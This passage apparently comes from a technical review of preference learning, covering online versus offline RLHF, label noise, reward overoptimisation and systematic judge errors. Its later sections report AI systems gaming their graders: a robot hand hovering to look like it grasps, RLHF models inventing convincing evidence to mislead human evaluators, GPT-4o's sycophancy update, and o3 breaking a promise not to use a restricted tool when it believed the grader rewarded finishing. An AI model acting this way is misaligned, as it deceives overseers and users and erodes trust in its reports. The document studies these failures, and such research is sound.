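Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when they can represent both. In many tasks the reward is simpler than the best policy. A reward model for a maze only has to learn that a path should reach the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to learn which way to turn in every cell.

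Training a reward model therefore tends to find a simple reward, and reinforcement learning then finds the best policy for it. Together, the two stages search only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, which are a small part of $\Pi$, while offline training searches all of $\Pi$. Searching a larger set generally takes more data, as the $\log|\Pi|$ in the bounds for behaviour cloning shows.

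Although every policy corresponds to a reward, the policy is harder to learn because turning a reward into a policy takes reinforcement learning, while turning a policy into a reward only takes a logarithm. To choose the next word well, a policy has to account for the reward of every way the summary could continue. DPO has to learn to do this directly from the comparisons.

There is some evidence that judging summaries is a simple task. When Swamy and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of several summaries, a reward model much smaller than the policy did almost as well as one of the same size, and a larger one did no better.

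### When the advantage should vanish

If this explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage when judging is as hard as doing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways.

They first made the writing easier by asking for two-word summaries, which cut the maximum length from 53 tokens to 5. If writing a summary took only one decision, the policy could be read directly from the reward, and a two-word summary is close to that case. With these short summaries, online training improved the win rate by only about one point.

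They then made judging harder by replacing the preferences with ROUGE-L, a score that counts how many words a summary shares, in order, with a particular human-written one. To score summaries accurately, a reward model would have to encode the human-written summary of every post, and a policy with the same information could output that summary directly. Online training gave no improvement, but a further pass of offline training helped slightly, so the policy could still be improved.

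Both results fit the explanation, but they could also have other causes. When summaries are only two words long, a fixed dataset can cover most of the reasonable ones, so offline training misses less. If the reward model can't predict ROUGE-L accurately, that alone would make online training fail.

The advantage should also vanish with enough data, because a perfect judge adds no information once the comparisons determine the right action in every state. But Swamy and colleagues found that the difference stayed roughly constant as they varied the number of comparisons. The advantage should also vanish once the policy chooses actions as well as the judge evaluates them. When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on answers the models had themselves approved, the gap between judging and answering nearly disappeared in two or three rounds.

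### Evidence from other work

Learning theory supports the idea that a simple reward takes less data to learn. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) constructed a task in which only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward. With $n$ comparisons, DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$, while a reward model fitted to use few features can achieve about $k\log d/n$. If 10 of 10,000 features matter, DPO needs roughly a hundred times as many comparisons to reach the same error, ignoring constants.

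The same paper shows when learning a reward model first can hurt performance. If the reward class contains the true reward but the policy class lacks the ideal policy, RLHF does at least as well as DPO when both have unlimited data. If the policy class is adequate and the reward class isn't, DPO does at least as well as RLHF. Neither result accounts for judges who can be misled, a problem that would affect both methods.

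*Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) restates a related result by Setlur and colleagues that compares judging with ordinary imitation. When experts solve the same problem in many different ways, an imitator's shortfall shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the amount of data, while learning to verify solutions can shrink the shortfall as fast as $1/n$. A hundred times as much data then divides the shortfall by at most 10 for the imitator and by as much as 100 for the verifier. An imitator has to learn how often experts use each method, but a verifier only needs to learn which solutions work.

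*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) found that reinforcement learning with a 20-billion-parameter judge did better than imitation of a 120-billion-parameter model. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, SFT on the larger model's answers lowered the score from 87.6% to 83.6%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 89.6%. Part of this difference may be because the model lost abilities when it trained on another model's text.

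The judge still has to be good enough for the task. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems whose answers are hard to check. Training a judge of the same size produced no better a policy than prompting that judge, but training a 32-billion-parameter judge did help. The judge's size had mattered little for summaries, which suggests that these mathematical answers are harder to judge.

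The main evidence against the explanation is that a policy can learn to judge without learning to write. Swamy and colleagues had found that DPO's reward model, which is defined by the policy's probabilities, was less accurate than an ordinary one, and thought this was because the policy had to learn the harder task of writing. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that it doesn't have to. They also trained a small language model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The model's probabilities identified the correct route 99.3% of the time, against 98.0% for an ordinary reward model, but it couldn't generate a single correct route.

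Razin and colleagues found that DPO's implicit reward depends too much on the exact words. They trained an ordinary reward model and an implicit one to prefer answers that agreed with a statement, then paraphrased the answers. The ordinary model was still right every time, while the implicit one was right only about 2% of the time. Raising the probability of particular words can lower that of other words with the same meaning. This result weakens one argument for the simple-reward explanation, but it doesn't show that searching for a good policy is as easy as searching for a good reward. The result also fits Tang and colleagues' finding that policies trained offline were better at judging answers than at writing them.

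Even with a reliable judge, demonstrations can teach a model faster. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on tasks that a program could check. One pass through the demonstrations raised its average score from 0.311 to 0.785, while 15 steps of reinforcement learning raised it only to 0.314. Fifteen steps is very few, so the result doesn't show what longer training would achieve.

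## Random mistakes in human judgements

A contractor who compares summaries all day will sometimes click on the wrong one. Suppose such slips reverse a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels, whatever the summaries contain, and that summary A would otherwise win a share $p$ of its comparisons with B. The share that A wins in the recorded data is then

$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

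If A truly beats B 80% of the time and 20% of the labels are flipped at random, A wins 68% of the recorded comparisons. A stays ahead for any flip rate below 50%, but a 20% flip rate reduces the gap between the two Bradley-Terry scores from $\log(0.80/0.20)=1.39$ to $\log(0.68/0.32)=0.75$.

Randomly flipped judgements shrink large reward gaps more than small ones. If 20% of judgements are flipped, no summary can win more than 80% of its recorded comparisons, so no gap can exceed 1.39. The lead of a summary that truly wins 99% of the time falls from 4.6 to 1.35. The reward model therefore underestimates how much worse a disastrous answer is than a slightly clumsy one.

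This can change what a policy does even though the ranking is intact. In the earlier example, the judges' preferences led the policy to answer, rather than say "I don't know", whenever it was more than 25% confident. If a fifth of the judges' labels are flipped, the threshold rises to 32%.

### What more labels can and cannot fix

Random flips also make each label less informative. If people prefer response A to response B 80% of the time, a flip rate of 20% reduces A's lead over an even split from 30 percentage points to 18. The number of labels needed to detect a lead grows as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate, so it takes 2.8 times as many labels at a flip rate of 20%, 25 times as many at 40% and 2,500 times as many at 49%. The extra labels don't all have to be for the same pair, because a reward model generalizes across similar pairs.

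With enough labels, the ranking is correct. The estimated gap still converges to 0.75 instead of 1.39, but anyone who knows the flip rate can undo this shrinkage by solving the equation above for $p$.

None of this holds if the flip rate depends on the item. If annotators reverse 60% of the comparisons in which the worse answer contains a confident technical falsehood, the recorded preference for the better answer falls from 80% to 44%, and more labels only reinforce the wrong ranking in the reward model. Even when every item's flip rate is below 50%, the gaps shrink by different amounts, so no single adjustment restores them.

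Some apparent errors are disagreements. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) contrast two pairs of replies. In the first pair, one reply changes a requested meeting time from 10 AM to 2 PM, and nearly everyone will mark it as worse. In the second, one reply offers practical help and the other offers sympathy, and reasonable people disagree about which is better.

Suppose 60% of the labels on the second pair favour practical help. The annotators might all slightly prefer it, they might all strongly prefer it but choose the other response by mistake 40% of the time, or they might form two groups that disagree with each other but are each entirely consistent. The labels look the same in all three cases, and collecting more of them only measures the 60% more precisely. Telling the cases apart requires other information, such as who gave each label and whether they would give it again.

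### How noisy are real preference datasets?

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the noise in five public datasets as the share of examples that Cleanlab flagged. Cleanlab is a tool that looks for examples whose label conflicts with a classifier's prediction.

| Dataset | Labelled by | Examples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.4% |
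| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

HH-RLHF's annotators probably weren't eleven times as careless as HelpSteer's. A flag means only that the classifier predicted a different label, and a classifier that did no better than chance would disagree with about half the labels. HelpSteer contains ratings of single replies, while HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, records which of two replies a person preferred. Pan and colleagues' method works on single replies, so they probably gave Cleanlab the HH-RLHF replies one at a time too. If so, a mediocre reply would be labelled good when paired with a bad one and bad when paired with an excellent one, which makes the labels hard to predict even if nobody made a mistake.

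Other methods give different figures for HH-RLHF. In *RLTHF* (2025), a model's judgements differed from 25% of the dataset's labels and from 20% of those in TL;DR, a set of comparisons of Reddit summaries. Reversing the disputed labels improved the policies trained with DPO, so most of those labels were probably wrong.

Error rates can also be estimated from how often people agree. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) found that 50 online participants agreed with the HH-RLHF labels 56% of the time, and cited 63% agreement between the dataset's annotators and researchers. If each pair of responses had one right answer, and both labellers made mistakes independently at the same rate, these figures would imply error rates of about 33% and 25%. The true error rates would be lower if some of the disagreement came from different preferences.

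I doubt that 39% of the labels are random flips. If they were, even a perfect judge would match only 61% of the recorded labels. A small reward model in Wu's experiments stayed above 61% after Wu had flipped a further 30% of its training labels.

Asking annotators to explain their choices may not catch many slips. Wu's participants chose the better of two replies and then had to justify the choice, but in 200 cases the page showed them the reply they had rejected in place of the one they had chosen. The participants noticed 9% of these swaps. Errors in processing can also go unnoticed. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that people found only by inspecting the data months after its release. Correcting it changed the preferred reply in nearly half of the examples.

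### Training reward models on worse labels

Researchers can also flip labels deliberately, which adds a known error rate to whatever noise was already there. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), reward models kept their accuracy until 30–40% of the labels were flipped, while their confidence in the preferred answer drifted towards 50%. The arithmetic predicts this pattern. On UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of the labels also improved calibration, reducing the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 0.183 to 0.086, presumably because the original model was overconfident.

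Accuracy fell sooner in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on human comparisons with seven levels, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", and tested it on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons. They corrupted a label by replacing it with one of the seven levels at random. Ignoring ties, about half of these random labels still identify the better response, so corrupting 50% of the labels is roughly like flipping 25%.

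| Labels replaced at random | Roughly equivalent flip rate | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.843 |
| 25% | 12.5% | 0.804 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.757 |
| 75% | 37.5% | 0.722 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.532 |

Some of the variation is probably chance. For example, accuracy on the reasoning questions rose from 0.619 to 0.724 as corruption increased from 50% to 75%. Moving every label up or down by one level instead gave an overall accuracy of 0.846. This suggests that the damage came from mistakes about which answer is better, since mistakes about how much better it is were nearly harmless.

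Wu measured both accuracy and the reward gap using HH-RLHF. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered the accuracy of an 86-million-parameter model by only 0.9 percentage points. But its average reward gap halved at a flip rate of about 16%, and that of a 2-billion-parameter model halved at about 33%. For a pair with a true win rate of 80%, the gap should theoretically halve at 22%. The scores also followed answer length more closely as the labels became noisier.

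The effect also depended on which labels Wu flipped. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. Wu attributes this to close pairs contributing most to learning. That explanation is incomplete, because a reversed clear pair contradicts the model more strongly and so produces a larger gradient. Still, the finding suggests that tests with uniform noise may underestimate the harm from human mistakes, which are more likely on close pairs. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) likewise found that the 20% of the data with the weakest preferences harmed the reward model, and that reversing those labels helped.

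### From the reward model to the policy

Smaller reward gaps keep the policy closer to the reference model. Take two answers to which the reference model gives equal probability, with the 80% win rate and 20% flips from before. At $\beta=0.5$, the ideal RLHF policy chooses the better answer 94% of the time if the labels are correct and 82% if they are noisy. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.27 would bring the noisy figure back to 94%. But noise shrinks large gaps proportionally more than small ones, so no single value of $\beta$ corrects every pair.

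Wu tested how label noise affects choosing the best of several answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, each noisy reward model selected the answer it scored highest, and a reward model trained on the original labels scored the selected answer. The benefit of choosing declined as the noise increased and disappeared when 50% of the labels were flipped, at which point the labels carry no information. Even then, the noisy reward model's highest score kept rising as the number of answers increased. A rising score is not evidence that the labels were good, because the highest of 64 scores is nearly always higher than the highest of two.

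Estimates of the damage to trained policies vary widely. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites a result in which 10% more flips cut a policy's win rate by 30%, far more than most of the reward-model results suggest. This may be because accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to how much a policy's performance will drop.

### Wrong answer keys

The sharpest dispute about noise concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the model's final answer against an answer key. This method uses no human comparisons and no learned reward model.

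Some researchers reported that reinforcement learning tolerates very inaccurate answer keys. Shao and colleagues found that, on MATH-500, a model trained on entirely incorrect answers scored within 5% of one trained on correct answers. Lv and colleagues reported large gains even when 40% of the rewards were randomly flipped.

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) re-examined the first group's data and found that 8 of 20 sampled "incorrect" answers were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had rejected the same answer in a different format. They removed 16.4% of the dataset and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the remaining 12,769 problems. Its accuracy was now 8–10% lower than with correct answer keys, and no better than when the reward checked only the format of the answer.

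The wrong answers in these keys came from the model itself and stayed the same throughout training, so the model earned reward for repeating mistakes it already tended to make. Its average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct keys. If rewards are instead flipped independently on each attempt with a 40% probability, a correct attempt still earns 0.6 on average and an incorrect one 0.4, so learning can continue. Lv and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with Zhu and Kang's. Zhu and Kang object to it because real checkers give the same verdict every time.

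Human errors in answer keys did similar damage. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with database queries, and had to correct 372 of them. Five models trained on the uncorrected examples were 5.7–12.1% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones. An algorithm designed to correct for random noise did not consistently help. It had also failed on the mathematics problems when half of the keys were wrong, even though the researchers had given it the true error rate.

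These results show that how well a method tolerates random flips is weak evidence of how well it tolerates mistakes tied to particular questions. They don't measure how well RLHF tolerates noisy comparisons.

### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

When the flips really are random, a change to the loss can remove their average effect. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derived one for DPO. Let $L_{rec}$ be the ordinary DPO loss on a pair as recorded, and $L_{rev}$ the loss on the same pair with the label reversed. Their loss is

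$$\hat L = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L_{rec} - \varepsilon\,L_{rev}}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

To see why it works, write $L$ for the loss with the true label and $L'$ for the loss with the wrong one. The record is right with probability $1-\varepsilon$, so the average of $\hat L$ is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)L-\varepsilon L'\big]+\varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)L'-\varepsilon L\big]}{1-2\varepsilon} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}\,L = L$$

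The $L'$ terms cancel. Suppose the policy gives the truly better answer an 80% chance of winning, so $L=0.22$ and $L'=1.61$. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the corrected loss is −0.24 if the record is right and 2.07 if it is flipped. The average of these, weighted by 0.8 and 0.2, is 0.22, which equals $L$.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested the loss by training a policy, GPT-2 Large, to write positive film reviews, with 40% of the training labels flipped. They applied the same correction to the reward model in ordinary RLHF, which trained the policy with the PPO algorithm. They also tried *label smoothing*, which trains the model not to be fully certain of any label. The table gives the average score of the final reviews, out of 1.

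| Method | Correct labels | 40% flipped | Flipped, with smoothing | Flipped, with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| RLHF with PPO | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

These conditions were ideal because every pair had a clear winner before the flips and every label was equally likely to be flipped. On the unmodified HH-RLHF labels, with an assumed flip rate of 10%, the correction raised a 7-billion-parameter model's gain over SFT from 46% to 51%.

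Nobody knows the flip rate of a real dataset, and a wrong guess can do harm. If A wins 68% of the recorded comparisons, a flip rate of 20% implies a true win rate of 80%, but a flip rate of 30% implies 95%. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing the flip rate by cross-validation.

The correction also pushes harder on every pair. In DPO, the push towards the recorded winner fades as the policy favours that winner more strongly. The corrected loss adds a constant $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ to the size of that push, which is 0.33 at a flip rate of 20% and 2 at 40%. Because this constant never fades, a policy flexible enough to fit each label separately can lower the loss without limit by favouring the recorded winner ever more strongly in every pair, including those with flipped labels. The theoretical guarantee avoids this by bounding the policy's parameters.

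The cancellation fails if the flip rate varies between items. Xu and colleagues therefore estimate a separate rate for each pair from the length of the answers, how predictable the text is and the policy's own reward gap. Their method ignores pairs with an estimated rate of 50% and can reverse the labels of pairs above it. Because the estimate relies partly on the policy's reward gap, the method may discount the labels that would have corrected a mistaken policy. *CleanRM* points out that rates for individual items generally can't be recovered from noisy labels alone, and uses a small set of verified labels to estimate them. But where annotators have different preferences rather than making mistakes, even a verified label reflects a decision about whose preference counts.

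### The same errors in demonstrations

In the simplest case, random errors harm a cloned policy and an RLHF policy equally. Suppose there are two possible actions, A and B, and A is always better. If demonstrators choose B by mistake 20% of the time, a clone that samples its actions at a temperature of 1 chooses A 80% of the time, and one with a temperature of 0.5 does so 94% of the time. If judges instead prefer B by mistake 20% of the time, the learned reward for A is 1.39 higher than for B. With a reference policy that is split evenly, the RLHF policy then chooses A 80% of the time at $\beta=1$ and 94% at $\beta=0.5$. $\beta$ has the same effect as the clone's temperature, and lowering either one can bring the probability of A arbitrarily close to 100%.

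When there are more than two possible actions, imitation learning can tolerate a higher error rate than RLHF. The right action can still be the most common one even if most demonstrations are wrong, as with the simulated experts who each knew only 20% of the facts. A comparison has only two outcomes, so a flip rate above 50% reverses the ranking.

On long tasks, random mistakes do less damage when people judge whole attempts than when they demonstrate each step. A clone that copies a slip rate of 1% per step spoils 63% of its 100-step runs, as in the earlier example. If judges slip in 1% of their comparisons of whole runs, the reward gaps barely change. The same error rate can therefore do different amounts of damage, and anyone designing a fair experiment would have to decide what to hold equal.

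None of the experiments above makes that comparison, since they corrupt only the judgements or the answer keys. Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026) come closest in *RoDiF*. They cloned robot policies from demonstrations, then fine-tuned them on preferences, and the policies still performed well when 30% of the preference labels were corrupted. But they didn't add matching errors to the demonstrations, so the result doesn't show whether training is more robust to errors in demonstrations or in preferences.

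## Systematic mistakes in human judgements

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand that was trained to grasp an object using people's comparisons of its behavior. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The judges all saw the scene from the same angle, so adding more judges at that angle would not have helped.

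Random mistakes leave the ranking of answers intact, but a mistake that most judges share can put a bad answer above a good one. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to give more answers like the bad one. Even a mild bias can have a large effect. Suppose 5% of an SFT model's answers flatter the user, and judges choose the flattering answer 60% of the time when two answers are otherwise equally good. In the Bradley-Terry model, flattery then adds $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ to the reward. The ideal RLHF policy multiplies the odds of flattery by $e^{0.41/\beta}$, which is about 58 at $\beta=0.1$. This raises the share of flattering answers from 5% to 75%, whereas a clone of the SFT model would still flatter 5% of the time.

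A policy can exploit a judge's mistake without aiming to deceive. In the AXRP podcast interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024), Emmons describes a definition of "deceptive inflation" that refers to the judge's beliefs. One condition is that people overestimate the true reward by more than they would under the best possible policy. For example, if a robot hand really grasps an object, the judges are right and the overestimate is zero. If the hand only hovers, they overestimate the reward because they believe it grasped the object.

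*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three rewards: what developers want, what a human judge with limited time approves of, and what the reward model scores highly. Collecting more comparisons makes the reward model match the judge more closely, but it doesn't correct the judge's mistakes.

### Pushing a reward model too far

*Overoptimisation* means raising the score on an imperfect reward until true quality falls. Measuring it requires knowing the true quality of a great many answers, and human labels are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a model in place of the human judges:

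1. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, from the InstructGPT project, served as the "gold" judge. Its score counted as true quality by definition.
2. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers and always preferred the one it scored higher.
3. Smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from these comparisons.
4. The researchers optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

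They optimised using reinforcement learning and *best-of-n sampling*, in which the policy generates $n$ answers and the proxy selects the one it scores highest.

The KL divergence between best-of-n and the original policy has a simple formula. Rank the possible answers to a prompt by proxy score, and let $u$ be the share that score below a given answer. For a random answer, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ answers, it has density $nu^{n-1}$, so

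$$KL = \int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n=16$ this is $2.77-0.94$, or about 1.8 nats, the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural. Reaching 5.9 nats takes 1,000 samples, and reaching 10 takes 60,000.

With $d=\sqrt{KL}$, and the gold score of the original policy set to zero, the gold scores closely followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{RL}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

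The constant $\alpha$ describes the early gain, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. Both are fitted separately for each method, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL coefficient. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. The proxy score keeps rising in both cases. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

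Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. At equal proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

Larger reward models gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ changed roughly with the logarithm of model size. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size predicted the gold judge's choices hardly better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons didn't raise the gold score, while training once on four times as many did. A larger policy gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but both reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence.

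### Why the true score falls

Random error in the proxy would not explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both follow a normal distribution. Each extra point of proxy score then brings, on average,

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

points of gold score. If the two variances are equal, half of every gain is real. The gain can become small, but it can't turn into a loss. Gao and colleagues did observe losses, so the proxy's errors must either have had a different distribution, such as one with more extreme values, or have depended on the answer. In the second case, optimisation can lead the policy to kinds of answer that the proxy systematically overrates.

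These experiments used models from the GPT-3 family, but researchers have since found the same pattern elsewhere, including in methods such as DPO that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined these methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. The curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting the training objective for answer length didn't stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

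Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the number of comparisons. Their gold judge had 70 billion parameters, their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion, and the largest dataset held 300,000 comparisons. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the best achievable gain grew roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}}$$

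This fitted the measurements closely, with $R^2$ between 97% and 99%, and it held up when they made the labels noisy.

Extra data helps little because the limit on the gain depends on the logarithm of the amount of data. In the theoretical model, the gain is at most that of choosing the best answer among those that appear in the comparisons and are relevant to the prompt. With 200 such answers, the limit is about 3.3 standard deviations of quality, and with 2,000 it is about 3.9, so ten times the data raises it by only about 20%. A KL budget larger than the data supports does not raise the limit and risks overoptimisation.

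All of these experiments used a model as the judge and treated its preferences as correct. They measure how optimisation exploits the difference between a reward model and its judge. A gold model that judged from the same camera angle as the humans would have counted the hovering robot hand as a success.

### Real judges

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF also exploits human mistakes, using two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Thirty-five experienced readers evaluated the answers and had three minutes per question. Ten students with programming experience evaluated the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more when they judged correctly.

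The starting models had about 7 billion parameters and had learned by SFT to imitate either human arguments or correct programs. Wen and colleagues then trained each model with reinforcement learning. For questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. For programs, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded passing the two easiest tests. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

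In the table, the error rate is the share of all outputs that evaluators misjudged. The last column gives the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct, counting only items that both models got wrong.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Error rate, SFT → RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, SFT → RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
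| Questions, reward from chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose while correctness barely changed. With the reward from similar arguments, the evaluators did worse than if they had tossed a coin.

Evaluators spent slightly longer on the RLHF model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become less careful. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after RLHF, which shows that the result did not depend on a few gullible people. Wen and colleagues also used the same reinforcement learning method to train models directly on correctness. These models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

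Before RLHF, the models also invented evidence, but it was sometimes irrelevant or contradicted their conclusion. After RLHF, the invented evidence was more convincing and the arguments were more consistent. Incorrect programs were also harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. In one example, the evaluator's tests revealed errors in the SFT model's program, which passed 58% of the benchmark's full test suite, but not in the RLHF model's program, which passed only 27%.

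The time limits matter because readers without them had established the correct answers to the questions. The programming result is also weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF because the researchers wrote the reward themselves. The result with general chatbot preferences is the most worrying because nobody designed that reward around these evaluators' weaknesses.

### The GPT-4o update

A similar failure reached the public in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

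OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to memory and training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. In its first explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Because several changes were made at once, these accounts can't establish how much of the flattery came from the reward based on user ratings.

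OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and decided to release the model because of the users' reactions. Measuring whether users like a model can't show that they like the wrong thing. The evaluation had the same bias as the reward, so the flattery looked like an improvement.

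### Policies that aim at the grader

So far, the policy has only needed to learn which kinds of answer score well. A more capable policy might represent the grader itself (a reward model, a program that checks answers or a person) and work out what it rewards. Such a *reward-seeking* policy behaves exactly like a well-intentioned one as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, developed a way to test whether a model follows its grader's preferences. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, stating that the grader rewards one behaviour while OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed, then gave both copies the same tasks. If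 the model follows the grader, its behaviour should differ between the copies in the direction of the grader's supposed preference. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how AI systems behave, so the model had no behaviour to copy from them.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. The full paper, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports how often it broke the promise:

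| Stage of training | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise at close to the higher rate even before it had seen any documents. On 14 sets of coding tasks involving harmless preferences, such as the type of quotation mark, the model also sided with the grader more often, on average, as training progressed. Its preferences among users, leadership and a fictional EU law changed comparatively little.

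Training a model to cheat on tests strengthened the effect. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. A second model, Kimi K2.5, changed far less after similar training.

The result may not hold for every training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The amount or kind of training could explain the difference. The o3 run was also meant to improve capabilities, so these results don't directly show how often RLHF on human preferences produces reward-seeking.

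### Which habits spread

Several groups have borrowed equations from evolutionary biology to predict which traits reinforcement learning will spread. Let $z(y)$ measure how strongly an answer $y$ shows a trait, and let an update change the policy from $\pi$ to $\pi'$. In its simplest form, the Price equation states that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[z]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[z] = \operatorname{Cov}_{\pi}\!\left(\frac{\pi'(y)}{\pi(y)},\,z(y)\right)$$

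The ratio is the factor by which the update changes an answer's probability. Training makes it larger for answers with high rewards, so traits that accompany high reward become more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) confirmed this in a small simulated policy, where the reward depended on an action's quality and the trait was only correlated with quality. For example, if careful answers tend to be long, a judge who rewards only carefulness will still make the policy's answers longer.

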